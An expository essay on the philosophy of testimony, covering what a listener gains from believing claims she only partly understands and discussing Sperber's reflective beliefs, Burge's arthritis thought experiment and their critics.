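# What a listener gains from believing testimony they do not understand

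## Three ways of not understanding what you are told

The epistemology of testimony is the study of what people can learn from what others tell them. Most of what anyone believes about history, medicine or distant countries rests on testimony, and people often accept what they hear while understanding little or none of it. A patient accepts a diagnosis in words she could not define, a child accepts that there are numbers below zero, and a reader accepts a theorem after giving up on the proof. Philosophers disagree about what such a person gains, partly because "understand" covers several things, and a listener can lack one of them without lacking the others.

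### Testimony, belief, knowledge, warrant

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" for any occasion on which one person tells another something, in speech or in writing, and not just in court. Some philosophers want a narrower definition. C. A. J. Coady required, among other things, that the speaker be competent on the matter and that the statement be evidence for what it asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a counterexample in which a man known to be hopeless on the subject announces that humans burst into flame all the time. He has surely testified, even though he is a bad witness. The wide definition separates the question of whether somebody has told you something from the question of whether you should believe it.

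Testimony may also come from machines. People judge a thermometer by its accuracy, not its honesty, whereas they challenge a human informant and hold her to what she said. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in practice people treat AI output as testimony, whether or not it really is.

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. A claim, which philosophers call a "proposition", is what a sentence expresses, so "It is raining" and "Il pleut" express the same one. Knowledge takes more than a true belief. In an example of Sanford Goldberg's, Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and believes him when he tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. Fred is, for once, making it up, but Barney happens to have been there. Wilma's belief is true and she has not been careless, yet she does not know where Barney was, because she is right by luck.

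Warrant is the support a belief needs to be a candidate for knowledge. Sometimes it consists of reasons the believer could cite. It can also be support she has without being able to cite anything, which *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, like the philosopher Tyler Burge, calls entitlement. A small child who learns from her mother that the stove is hot presumably has entitlement, if she has any warrant.

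### When a listener may believe a speaker

The longest-running dispute in the field is about how much of the warrant for her belief a listener has to supply. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on other testimony. On this view, the support testimony gives reduces to that of perception, memory and inference. She might reason, for example, that people like the speaker have usually been right about things like this, so he is probably right now. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what she hears unless she has good reason to doubt the speaker or the claim. Reid argued that if trust grew out of experience, it would be weakest in childhood, but it is strongest then.

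Reductionists and anti-reductionists both face difficult cases. A three-year-old has checked hardly any of her parents' reports and still seems to learn from them, and a traveller in a strange city seems entitled to believe the first passer-by who tells him where his hotel is. Reductionists struggle to explain both cases, though James Van Cleve accepts that children's early beliefs have only a practical justification. Against anti-reductionism, Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be foolish of her to believe it. Some anti-reductionists reply that she may believe it. There are also compromises, such as Elizabeth Fricker's, which requires adults to have positive reasons but exempts the very young.

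Neither theory covers a listener who does not understand, because both assume understanding before the question of trust comes up. The reductionist's inference starts from the premise "he is telling me that such-and-such", which a listener cannot form without grasping the such-and-such. Peter Graham's anti-reductionist principle, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confers support on a listener who "comprehends" what the speaker presents as true. *Believing the Incomprehensible God* (Rooney 2020) accordingly treats how fully a listener must understand the content as a separate problem from the transmission of knowledge.

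### What can go missing

Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* lists at least four kinds of understanding: of why something is so, of a thing or a subject (combustion, New York City), of what an experience is like, and of what words mean. Two of these matter most here. Linguistic understanding is grasping which claim a speaker's words express. Explanatory understanding is grasping why the claim holds, including how the explanation connects with what it explains.

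A listener can have a linguistic understanding of a statement without believing it. *The justification of comprehension-based beliefs* (Grodniewicz 2022) gives an example in which Ruth tells a friend that there is a full moon tonight, and he forms two beliefs, one about what she said and one about the moon. If he had suspected that she was teasing, he would have understood her just as well but formed no belief about the moon.

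**A listener may not grasp what the speaker said.** This happens every day in medicine. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) asked 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair, none with medical training, what a doctor would mean by various stock phrases. Two thirds knew that "your nodes are positive" meant that their cancer had spread. Nine per cent knew that "febrile" means feverish. Four people knew that an "occult infection" is a hidden one, and more thought it had something to do with a curse. Patients in a real consultation may understand more, because they can ask the doctor to explain and these volunteers could not. But the volunteers were well educated, and 65% had at least a bachelor's degree.

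Only 11% of people in the survey could interpret an instruction to be "NPO", the hospital abbreviation for taking nothing by mouth, but 75% of the same people understood "nothing by mouth". Most of them evidently had the idea but didn't know the abbreviation for it. Other listeners lack the idea itself. Hazlett distinguishes interpreting a speaker, with her accent and her ambiguities, from using the concepts that her claim requires, which can be hard when the speaker is an expert. A glossary may be enough for someone who is stuck on "NPO", but someone without the concept has to learn some of the subject.

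Listeners also do not always notice that they don't understand. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon* summarizes earlier research in which patients often had a poor grasp of terms such as "fracture" and "benign" even when they reported knowing them.

**Understanding the claim but not why it is true.** A friend tells you that sprinkling salt on crushed ice makes it colder. You understand the words, and you can check the claim by putting a thermometer in the bowl and watching the reading fall. But you may still have no idea why adding something at room temperature would cool the ice.

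**Grasping the claim but being unable to follow or check the grounds.** A doctor holds up an X-ray and tells a patient that her wrist hurts because she has broken a bone in it. She grasps the claim and understands why a broken bone would hurt, but she could not tell the X-ray from one of a healthy wrist. She lacks the skill to check the grounds, whereas other listeners lack access to them. Suppose a babysitter tells two parents that there is no ice cream left because the children ate it (the example is Hazlett's, with the babysitter added). The parents understand why the ice cream is gone. But they were out all evening, so they did not see or hear the children eat it, and an empty box is equally good evidence that the babysitter did.

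The last two failures are easy to confuse because "the reason" can mean either grounds or an explanation. Grounds are reasons for thinking that something is so, and an explanation is why it is so. The thermometer reading is a ground for believing that salted ice is colder, but it is not part of what makes the ice colder. So the friend's listener has grounds without an explanation, while the patient with the broken wrist has an explanation but has to take the grounds on trust.

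A listener can miss the claim and nothing else, but only if he has already grasped that claim in some other way, since nobody can explain or check a claim he has not grasped. Suppose a man with flu has just read 39 degrees on his thermometer, and knows that the body raises its temperature to fight an infection. His doctor then tells him that he is febrile, a word he does not know. He already has the fact, the evidence for it and the explanation. He has missed only that this is what the doctor told him, and her telling him has added nothing to what he knew about his temperature.

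### Believing a claim and believing that a sentence is true

A listener who trusts a speaker but does not understand the claim may still believe that the sentence is true. In 1979, Keith Donnellan distinguished knowing a truth that an utterance expresses from knowing that the utterance expresses a truth. García-Carpintero, in *Singular Thought and the Contingent A Priori*, illustrates the distinction with a remark in a language he does not speak. When a reliable speaker of that language assures him that the remark is true, he knows that it expresses a truth but has no idea which one.

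Put the case on a road. A lorry driver who reads no Welsh passes a sign in Welsh only, and his Welsh-speaking passenger says, "That's true, what it says there," and goes back to sleep. To get anything useful out of this the driver would have to reason as follows:

1. That sentence is true.
2. That sentence means that the road ahead is unsuitable for heavy vehicles.
3. So the road ahead is unsuitable for heavy vehicles.

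He has the first line on good authority, but he cannot reach the third without the second. He can infer that somebody has put up a true notice, presumably about the road, but not that he ought to turn round. An English driver who reads an English sign believes that the road is unsuitable for heavy vehicles and turns round, but she has no belief about any Welsh sentence. A person can therefore believe that the Welsh sentence is true without believing what it means, and vice versa.

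Swansea council once relied on a Welsh sentence without understanding it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Etc* (2008) recounts how the council sent the English wording for a sign barring heavy loads to a translation service and got an automated e-mail back. The council explained to Fox News (2015) that officials took the reply for the translation. The sign went up with Welsh text that began "I am not in the office at the moment". The officials falsely believed that the Welsh sentence meant the same as the English one. They did not come to believe that the translator was out, although this was the claim in the e-mail and anyone who could read Welsh understood it at once.

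A foreign language is the clearest case of not understanding, because the listener gets nothing from the words. Ordinary listeners usually understand part of what they are told. They recognise the grammar and most of the vocabulary and have an idea of the topic, so it can be hard to say whether they believe the claim or only trust that the sentence is true.

### What there is to gain

Suppose that a pharmacist tells a customer that grapefruit juice potentiates simvastatin, the cholesterol pill that he is handing her. From least to most, she might come away with any of these:

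1. **A true sentence to repeat.** She has never met the word "potentiates", but she trusts the pharmacist and can pass his sentence on to her sister.
2. **A belief with that content.** She believes that the juice makes the pill act more strongly.
3. **Knowledge that it is so.** Her belief is true, it has enough warrant, and she is not right by luck.
4. **Knowledge of why.** She also knows that it happens because the juice blocks an enzyme in the gut.
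5. **Explanatory understanding.** She sees how the one thing leads to the other. The enzyme normally breaks down much of the drug before it can reach the blood, so when the juice blocks the enzyme more of the drug gets through. She can work out for herself that the juice would make no such difference to a drug that the enzyme leaves alone.

The customer needs linguistic understanding to get from the sentence to the belief. To get from the belief to knowledge she needs warrant, but not necessarily any further understanding. Some of that warrant may depend on the pharmacist. If he was making things up, as Fred was, she may have only a lucky true belief, however carefully she listened. Even the lowest item can involve knowledge of a sort, since she may know that the sentence is true, but this is knowledge about a sentence and won't lead her to avoid grapefruit juice.

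Philosophers disagree about whether knowing why something happened differs from understanding why it happened. The usual test case is a person who knows that faulty wiring burned a house down but cannot see how wiring could start a fire. Hazlett doubts that ordinary speakers would say this person knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Explanatory understanding can also come easily. If you come home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it, you immediately understand why the pillow is in pieces.

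The three failures differ in which of these gains they rule out. Roughly, a listener who misses the claim gets only a sentence. One who misses the explanation can still know that the claim is true. One who cannot follow the grounds can in principle have every gain on the list, provided that trust in the speaker supplies the warrant. Each of these claims is open to challenge. If Burge is right, a patient who misuses the word "arthritis" can still have beliefs about arthritis, so someone with a poor grasp of a word may still get more than a sentence. Pollock (2021), in *Linguistic Understanding and Testimonial Warrant*, argues that a listener can grasp the right claim and still fall short of knowledge, because she understands the words too poorly to recognise evidence for or against it.

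## Sperber's reflective beliefs: holding a statement true because of its source

A listener who trusts a speaker but only half understands him will usually repeat what he said, defend it and draw a conclusion or two from it. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber gave an influential account of her state of mind in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs* (1997). He argued that the word "belief" is like "jade", which covers two minerals that look alike but differ in their chemistry. People use some beliefs directly, as they use the belief that it is raining when they pick up an umbrella. They hold others inside a further belief about where the statement came from or why it must be true.

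### The man who wanted a dragon killed

Sperber came to the question through fieldwork among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia. In August 1969, an old man called Filate asked him in great excitement to kill a dragon. Filate said it was golden all over, with a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck, and lived at most two days' walk away. Sperber respected Filate, who was neither senile nor drunk. In *On Anthropological Knowledge* (1985), Sperber asked how a sensible man could believe such a thing.

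Sperber thought that Filate did not believe in the dragon in the same way as he believed in cows. Many anthropologists would have assumed that he did, and answered that people of other cultures live in different worlds and that the belief was rational in Filate's. Sperber thought that they had misdescribed what needed explaining. He guessed that a trader had told Filate about the dragon on market day, and that Filate held on to the story as something he had heard from people who knew. If Sperber had asked how a heart of gold could beat, Filate would have said that he was only repeating what the dragon-killers reported. Sperber admits that he will never know what went on in Filate's head.

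Sperber combined this with the idea that people can believe something they only half understand. He called a half-understood thought "semi-propositional" because it does not identify one definite claim, much as an address without a house number does not identify one house. His example is a man who hears on the news that stagflation has become the main problem of Western economies but is not sure what "stagflation" means. The man can put the rest of the sentence in his own words and infer that Western economies have an important new problem, but he cannot form the thought that the journalist expressed.

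Perhaps the man takes the word to mean either a stagnant inflation or inflation combined with stagnation, and believes only that one or the other has become the main problem. Sperber argues against this with a case in which the main problem turns out to be a stagnant inflation but the journalist meant the combination. The either-or statement would be true, yet the man would conclude that he had been wrong, because he had believed what the journalist said and the journalist was wrong.

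Sperber concluded that it can be quite reasonable to believe a statement you do not understand. If you have good evidence about its source, you can treat it as a plain fact that the statement, rightly interpreted, is true. For example, if your parents have always been truthful, and they tell you that the diviner speaks the truth but in riddles, you may reasonably believe the diviner. You also commit yourself to very little, because the more readings a statement allows, the less you claim by saying that the right one is true. Sperber thought it could never be rational to treat the half-understood statement itself as a plain fact, because you cannot check it properly against the rest of what you know.

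### Beliefs that vouch for statements

Sperber's 1997 theory starts from the idea that any creature that acts on information needs somewhere to store it, so that a mouse, for example, runs when it registers an approaching cat. Humans have such a store too, and they freely use whatever is in it as a premise to infer other things and decide what to do.

Mary must believe some things just by having them in her store. These are her intuitive beliefs, and she need not know how she came by them or be able to defend them. A mental label could not replace the store. If her mind marked certain thoughts with the tag "I believe that", she might still only be wondering or daydreaming about them. For the tag to work, she would have to believe the tagged thought, which would take another tag, and so on forever.

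People can also think about thoughts and statements. Mary may believe that Peter thinks the Earth is flat, that John said it was flat, and that the idea is absurd. All three beliefs contain the idea that the Earth is flat, but Mary doesn't believe it herself, because each time a surrounding thought keeps it separate from her other premises. She can still reason about it by temporarily supposing that the Earth is flat, inferring that it is not spherical, and attributing that conclusion to Peter.

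Some thoughts contain a statement and imply that it is true, such as "everybody knows that real truffles are expensive". Sperber writes these as V(R), where R is the statement and V is the validating context, the part that supports it. V may be an appeal to an authority or to divine revelation, an argument, or a proof. V(R) as a whole is stored as an intuitive belief. People who accept it will also be willing to assert R and to agree when others assert it, which is what we ordinarily call believing R. If they hold R only as part of V(R), they believe it reflectively.

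Sperber gives three examples of people who believe what somebody tells them.

| Listener | Believes intuitively | Believes reflectively |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller at a station | The railway employee, who knows about such things, said that the last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11:45. | The last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11:45. |
| Lisa, in a science lesson | Her teacher, who is reliable, said that there are millions of "suns". There are millions of Sun-like things. There are millions of "suns", whatever he means by that. | There are millions of suns in the universe. |
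| Bob, at Sunday school | His teacher, who is reliable, said that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. This must be true, whatever it means. | The Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. |

The traveller understands everything he has heard, so he can also store the time of the train as a plain fact, and he probably does. He then believes it both reflectively and intuitively. When his companion asks about the last train and he answers "It is at 11:45", Sperber takes him to be speaking on the employee's authority, repeating what the employee said and endorsing it. Months later he may remember the time but not who told him.

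Lisa and Bob cannot do this. Lisa has always taken "the Sun" to name a single object. She guesses that "suns" are things like the Sun, but also that her teacher means something more exact. She can work out from the sentence that there are many suns, so she is not just reciting it as she might a Latin formula. But in Sperber's view she lacks the concept she would need to add her teacher's claim to her store. Bob knows every word in his sentence but has only the vaguest idea of what it would mean for those three to be one.

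### Why trusted statements do not all become plain facts

Somebody might object that the traveller's case is the normal one. On this view, people who trust a speaker add what he said to the facts they know, so V(R) is just a stage on the way to believing R. Sperber calls this thesis "disquotational incontinence". It holds that whenever a person has a statement inside a context that vouches for it, the person automatically stores the statement on its own as well. If people also always acted on that stored copy, reflective beliefs would have no role of their own and psychologists could ignore them.

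A quick argument for the thesis is that anyone who understands that V vouches for R must be ready to infer R from V(R), since it is hard to see what her understanding would amount to otherwise. And if she is ready to infer something spontaneously from her intuitive beliefs, we may as well say that she believes it intuitively. Sperber grants this last step. He also points out that people doubt statements, ponder them and accept them for the sake of argument without adding them to their intuitive beliefs, so his opponents have to assume a special mechanism for belief. But he does not rest his case on who has the burden of proof.

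Sperber's older argument is that reasoning freely from half-understood premises is dangerous, so a well-designed mind would handle them with more care. Suppose Bob treats the Trinity as a plain fact, just like the fact that the Son prayed to the Father. He can then conclude that the Son prayed to himself, without knowing whether this is a truth, a contradiction or his own misunderstanding.

Sperber concedes that this does not settle the matter, since our minds may simply be badly designed in this respect. In a 2010 reply to György Gergely's *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, he added that someone who reasons from a half-understood statement is likely to get stuck. If so, the statement may do little harm in the store of beliefs, because the believer can infer so little from it. People are most at risk when they wrongly think they have understood, and then they would not know to be careful.

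The argument Sperber thought stronger concerns the limits of a listener's stock of concepts. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At any given time a person has a limited stock of concepts, and her store can contain only what she can express with them.
2. She can nevertheless think about a word she does not understand by putting it in mental quotation marks, as in "'suns', whatever that means".
3. So she can have a statement containing that word inside a context that vouches for it.
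4. But she cannot move the statement into her store, because she has no concept to replace the quoted word.

If this is right, Lisa does not fail to infer R out of caution. She cannot do it at all.

The premise that nobody has every concept at once is hard to deny. The anthropologist Henry Sharp complained in *giant fish, giant otters, and dinosaurs* (1987) that Sperber's earlier theory was a kind of reductionism that depended on treating the brain as something like a computer. The 1997 argument assumes much less. Sperber writes as though people think in an inner language with its own vocabulary, but his argument works with any account of concepts that accepts this premise.

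The last step is more doubtful. By Sperber's description, Lisa already has in her store the thought that there are millions of "suns", whatever her teacher means by the word. That is very close to the statement she supposedly cannot put there. If a word in mental quotation marks can serve as a concept, then Lisa has a concept of suns, though a poor one, and nothing stops the statement from entering her store. Sperber has to say that she is only thinking about the concept, not thinking with it. I think most of the dispute is about whether that distinction holds up.

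Even if the argument works, it covers only half-understood statements. Sperber also wants to count many well-understood statements as reflective beliefs, including most of science. His example is that the prime factors of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37, which most people can establish only by painstaking calculation. Similarly, a chess beginner has to test one move after another to confirm that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate, whereas an expert may just see it. But someone who has done the calculation has every concept they need, so it is not clear why they should not store the answer as a plain fact. Sperber seems to use "intuitive" both for beliefs that people store without a validating context and for beliefs that they reach without effort, though a belief may well meet one condition without the other.

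### How the backing can change

Separating V from R helps describe a familiar kind of progress. A student believes a theorem because her teacher says it is one. Later she follows the proof and believes the theorem because of that. She still believes the same theorem, but in a new validating context.

Sperber finds the same change among mathematicians in the case of Fermat's conjecture, which states that for any whole number n greater than 2, the equation

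$$x^n + y^n = z^n$$

has no solution in whole numbers other than zero. Mathematicians were already surer of it than people are of most things they have observed. Before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, they believed it as a very well supported conjecture, and afterwards as a theorem. They did not merely become more confident. A conjecture is something to prove, but mathematicians can use a theorem as a premise in proving others. Everything they had already derived from Fermat's conjecture became a theorem along with it.

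People can believe a statement on authority even when they fully understand it. Someone who cannot follow Wiles's proof, for example, may still understand Fermat's Last Theorem and take it on authority. But in Sperber's view, people who believe a statement they only half understand are nearly always relying on authority. They can hardly judge the statement on its merits if they cannot tell quite what it means.

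In other cases the believer's grasp of R changes too. Sperber (2010), in *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, describes a child whose teacher tells her that there are negative numbers. They do not seem to fit her idea of what numbers are. But she understands that people write them with a minus sign and can do sums with them, and she trusts the teacher, so she accepts that they exist. After many exercises she understands them well enough for all practical purposes and comes to treat their existence as a plain fact. Her reflective belief let her keep the information until she knew what to do with it. Sperber had remarked in 1985 that the computers of the day rejected data in the wrong format, and that human beings would lose out by being so selective.

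### Is it a separate attitude, or belief at all?

Sperber counts holding a statement true without understanding it as a kind of belief. If belief required understanding, he argues, nobody would believe in the Trinity, which the Church itself regards as beyond human understanding, and anthropologists and historians would need a new word for much of what they study. He cares less about the word "belief" than about the claim that people hold things true in two different ways.

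Carlos Moya and Tobies Grimaltos, who were not writing about Sperber, give a reason to be stricter. In *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs* (2013), they argue that a person can consider a statement true without properly believing it. In their example, Henry, a librarian, sees Peter, who has a bad reputation, hiding two library books under his coat, and tells his colleague Sally that someone has stolen two books. Henry thinks this is true, but if he then finds that Peter had borrowed the books, he will not look for another thief, because all he properly believed was that Peter had taken them. Sally, who has only Henry's word for it, does believe that someone has stolen two books, so if she finds Peter's loan cards, she will suspect someone else.

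Moya and Grimaltos apply the same thinking to a man who hears a distinguished professor say that Molly Malone is extremely brilliant. He has no idea who she is, but he trusts the professor and sincerely repeats the remark. They hold that he properly believes only that there is exactly one woman called "Molly Malone" who is extremely brilliant. By the same reasoning, Lisa would properly believe only that there are millions of things of the kind her teacher calls "suns". This is almost exactly what Sperber puts in her store, so the disagreement is over whether she believes anything further. The stricter usage is coherent, but it has the awkward result that Lisa has not come to believe what her teacher told her. The same is true of anyone who is told something about a person they know only by name, which is how most of us know most historical figures.

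The philosopher François Recanati agrees that Lisa has a belief that supports the statement, but he denies that the statement's content is indefinite or that she holds it in any special way. In *Deferential Concepts* (2000), he argues that a listener who picks up an unfamiliar word acquires a concept whose content is whatever a competent speaker means by the word. On his view, Lisa believes in the ordinary sense that there are millions of suns, and only her concept is unusual.

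Sperber's own stagflation example seems to support Recanati. The man who heard the news is wrong if what the journalist meant is false, as we would expect if he had believed the journalist's claim all along. Recanati can also more easily explain how a child learning about negative numbers keeps believing the same thing while she finds out what it means. Neil Levy argues similarly in *Believing in Shmeliefs* about people who say they believe that the Earth is flat. Some philosophers think that such people mistake their imaginings for beliefs. Levy answers that some of these reports are insincere, and that we can explain much of the remaining evidence by what people believe, without supposing a different attitude.

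A good way to test whether Sperber or Recanati is right would be to see whether Lisa keeps the statement after she loses her belief about her teacher. If she holds the statement only inside that belief, she should lose both together. Her trouble reasoning about suns can't settle the question, because Recanati can attribute it to how little she knows about them. Gergely, a developmental psychologist, asked Sperber whether people with reflective beliefs must therefore remember their sources, which seemed unlikely to him because young children are notoriously bad at this. Sperber replied that they need only go on believing that the source, whoever it was, was authoritative, and that V may be as minimal as "it is said that".

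This makes the theory fit what we know about children, but also much harder to test. If so little can serve as a validating context, it is hard to think of anything Lisa might do that would show whether she holds a reflective belief or an ordinary belief with a borrowed concept. On the evidence so far, Recanati's account of Lisa is simpler. Bob's case is less straightforward, because his teacher may understand the Trinity no better than he does, and then it is unclear whose concept he could be borrowing.

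### Witches, compost and rum

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch, who has argued with Sperber about this since the 1970s, thinks that religious beliefs are typically intuitive. He says that to the Zande of central Africa, witches are as obvious a part of their surroundings as cows. Sperber answers that a belief can be wholly familiar and self-evident without being intuitive in his sense. The Zande find out about witches through divination, which they trust on the authority of diviners, but they need neither to find out about cows.

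Sperber also found support in Bloch's fieldwork in Madagascar. Bloch asked Zafimaniry villagers whether thought requires language and whether animals think, and they gave sensible arguments. Then he asked whether trees think, and whether people think when they are asleep or dead. The villagers could not easily reconcile their rituals with common sense, and they left these questions unresolved. Sperber suggests that they were unsure exactly what they believed, rather than whether to believe what their elders told them.

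Bloch replied with two examples. He puts compost on his garden without thinking about who first recommended it. If his cabbages fail, he realises that he cannot explain how compost works, and he cannot follow a biochemist friend's explanation at all. He then imagines himself as a believer in the power of ancestors, who pours a little rum on the ground before drinking, as everyone he knows does. If he falls ill, he wonders whether he once forgot to pour the rum. He asks a wise man why the ancestors like rum, and only half understands the answer. Bloch sees no boundary between the two cases. He says that any belief, when examined, turns out to be reflective and only half understood.

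Sperber accepts that anyone can start looking for reasons for an intuitive belief, and will then hold it reflectively too. But he thinks it is much harder to get people to see that they never understood something they thought they understood. Philosophers have shown that "know" is surprisingly difficult to define, yet people still use the word sensibly to decide whom to trust.

Sperber thinks watering is a better gardening example than compost, and he proposes a test. He expects that gardeners who hear of a place with the same climate where nobody waters the plants will be puzzled or incredulous, and will expect the plants there to do worse. People who pour rum, he predicts, will not be especially surprised to hear of a place where nobody pours it, and will not conclude that misfortune must be common there. If both groups react as he expects, people evidently use the belief about watering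 as a premise about the world at large, but not the belief about rum. This is a good test that could be carried out, but Sperber only predicts its result. Even if he is right, the result would not show that people who pour rum have a different attitude to their belief, since they may simply believe that their own ancestors like rum.

Gergely accepted that people have half-understood beliefs but suspected that they take two different attitudes to them. A child who hears about negative numbers expects to find a clear meaning that is worth looking for. Believers in the Trinity may feel that they ought not to look for one, because the doctrine binds them together only as long as everyone leaves it mysterious. Sperber was open to the idea but asked how a child could tell at first which kind of statement she had met. Some people eventually understand a scientific claim that others never will, and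 a young child doesn't know which group she will be in. He thinks children take in religious statements the same way they take in obscure statements about numbers, expecting that they will probably make sense later. By the time they discover, perhaps in adolescence, that the religious statements will stay mysterious, they have held them for years and have other reasons to care about them.

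## Burge on incomplete understanding: having thoughts with concepts you have not mastered

Sperber thought that Lisa could not store her teacher's claim about suns as a plain fact, because she did not have the concept. He seems to have assumed that people must understand a concept reasonably well before they can think with it. Tyler Burge had argued against this assumption eighteen years earlier in *Individualism and the mental* (1979), where he described a man who is mistaken about what arthritis is but still has many beliefs about it. If Burge is right, a listener can believe exactly what a speaker told her while only partly understanding it.

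Thoughts are made up of concepts, much as sentences are made up of words. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, points out that "having" a concept can mean either being able to have thoughts that contain it or having mastered it. Someone who has mastered a concept must be disposed to use it in the ways that make it the concept it is, but she need not be able to define it or know much about the things it applies to. If she has mastered the concept of walking, for example, she will conclude from the fact that John is walking that he is moving, if the question comes up. She may still get it wrong when she is drunk or distracted. Incomplete understanding is using a concept, in thought or speech, without having mastered it.

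### The arthritis argument

Burge's argument has three steps. He begins with a man who is rational, speaks good English and has had arthritis for years. The man correctly believes that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers is more painful than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also believes he now has arthritis in his thigh, and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

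Next, Burge imagines the same man in a community that uses the word "arthritis" differently. Up to the moment when he speaks to his doctor, he has the same body, feels the same pains, and hears and says the same words. As before, he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody has corrected him. But in this community the word, as doctors and well-informed laymen use it and dictionaries define it, also covers various other rheumatoid ailments. These include the sort he has in his thigh, so he has made no mistake about the word.

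Finally, Burge asks what the man believes in this second community. His word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, and he has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. He therefore does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis, but has beliefs about a wider class of ailments. His thoughts differ between the two communities although nothing inside him differs. The doctor's correction cannot explain the difference because, as Burge remarks, the patient could have dropped dead right after speaking.

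This argument is not a proof, because one can consistently interpret the second community in other ways, as Sawyer (2003) notes in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, though this requires reinterpreting a great deal of what people say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, philosophers commonly rejected Burge's conclusion at first, but few still denied it by the early twenty-first century. They still disagree about how to reach it. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, holds that Burge's separate argument about a planet whose rivers contain something other than water fails, but that a different argument from the same story succeeds.

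Burge's conclusion is about what determines the contents of a person's mind, but the first step of his argument is more relevant to listeners who half understand what they are told. It assumes that somebody can believe a claim while only partly understanding it. This leaves open whether the belief is warranted, a question Burge took up in later work on trusting speakers. In 1979 he called incomplete understanding the key to the thought experiment. But Sawyer points out that he later reached a similar conclusion without it, by imagining a man who fully understands the word "sofa" and comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts. So a philosopher could reject the premise about half-understood claims and still accept what Burge says about minds.

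### Taking the patient at his word

Burge's main evidence is the way people ordinarily report beliefs. The doctor might tell a colleague, "He thinks he has arthritis in his thigh," and the colleague would not find this odd. Burge holds that we should take such reports literally unless we have a good reason not to, and the patient seems to give us none, since he is sincere, sane and generally good at English. Burge says he once believed that a fortnight was ten days, and he describes that belief using the word he had misunderstood. In 2007 he recalled that he came upon the argument partly by noticing how many words he used without fully understanding them.

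The patient's response to the doctor is further evidence. He treats the doctor as having shown that his belief was false. He could instead have said that by "arthritis" he had meant an ailment that can occur in thighs, and that he still thinks he has it. An Englishman who says that players mostly kick the ball in football would respond in this way to an American who disagreed. Once he had worked out what the American meant by the word, he would say that they were talking about different games, and he would not change his mind about football. Burge's patient defers to the doctor about what his word means, and he accepts that the ordinary meaning applied all along.

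The patient differs from people who merely pick the wrong word. A man who says that the dentist gave him an anecdote for the pain does not believe that the dentist told him a story. When somebody corrects him, he will change the word but not his belief. The patient responds to correction by revising a belief, and goes on using the same word. Burge accepts that slips of the tongue and malapropisms are exceptions to the literal reading.

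A report of what someone thinks can sound natural without being true. The man's friends might well say that he thinks dentists treat toothache with anecdotes, and none of them would mean it literally. Burge's case is therefore stronger if it relies less on how natural the report sounds and more on what the patient does when the doctor corrects him.

### Does he only believe something about a word?

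The main objection to Burge is that the patient believes only that he has an ailment called "arthritis" in his thigh. This is a metalinguistic belief, a belief about words, and he would have it in both communities. It would be false in one and true in the other only because people there use the name for different things, so Burge could no longer conclude that the man's thoughts differ. The objection also explains why a dictionary would have been enough to correct him, since his mistake would be about what the word means rather than what is wrong with his leg.

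Donnellan's distinction between knowing a truth and knowing that a sentence expresses one makes the objection more precise. According to the objector, the patient who accepts the sentence "I have arthritis in my thigh" believes that it expresses a truth but does not believe what it expresses. He would be in the same position as the lorry driver with the Welsh sign.

Burge grants that the patient has a false belief about the word, but denies that it is his only false belief. People who misunderstand a word usually have false beliefs about the world as well. The patient went to the doctor because he was afraid for his leg. To explain this fear, or why he expects the pain in his thigh to behave like the pain in his wrists, we have to mention his beliefs about a disease.

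Donnellan's distinction allows this, since people can have both kinds of knowledge at once, and fluent speakers nearly always do. The lorry driver has only one kind because he can infer little about the road from the sentence. The patient can infer from his sentence that his thigh has the same disease as his wrists, that it will probably go on hurting, and that things could be worse.

The objection also applies to the patient's true belief that he has arthritis in his wrists, which he may well have learned from a doctor. He understands the word no better in this case, so if his misconception makes the belief about his thigh a belief about a word, it does the same to the belief about his wrists. Most people would then have many beliefs about terminology and hardly any about diseases, taxes or car engines. Besides, a French patient who makes the same mistake about "arthrite" seems to have the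 same fear as the English one, though he may never have heard the English word.

### McKinsey, Davidson and Wikforss

Other critics accept that the patient's belief is about more than a word, but deny that it is the belief Burge attributes to him. McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, agrees that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He rejects the premise that this report tells us how the patient thinks of the disease. He takes it to mean that the patient believes, of arthritis, that he has it in his thigh. On this view, the patient thinks of arthritis as, say, "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'", and does not use the concept of arthritis. If he did use it, McKinsey argues, we would have to credit him with the absurd belief that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh.

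McKinsey supports this with a story in which the language has no word for arthritis. Arthur, a specialist, has discovered the condition but not yet named it. He tells a hypochondriac friend about his research, and the friend bets that he has the condition in his own thigh. It would again be true to say that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although there is no word whose meaning he could take from the experts. McKinsey concludes that the friend simply refers to the disease as the one Arthur is studying, and that Burge's patient does much the same.

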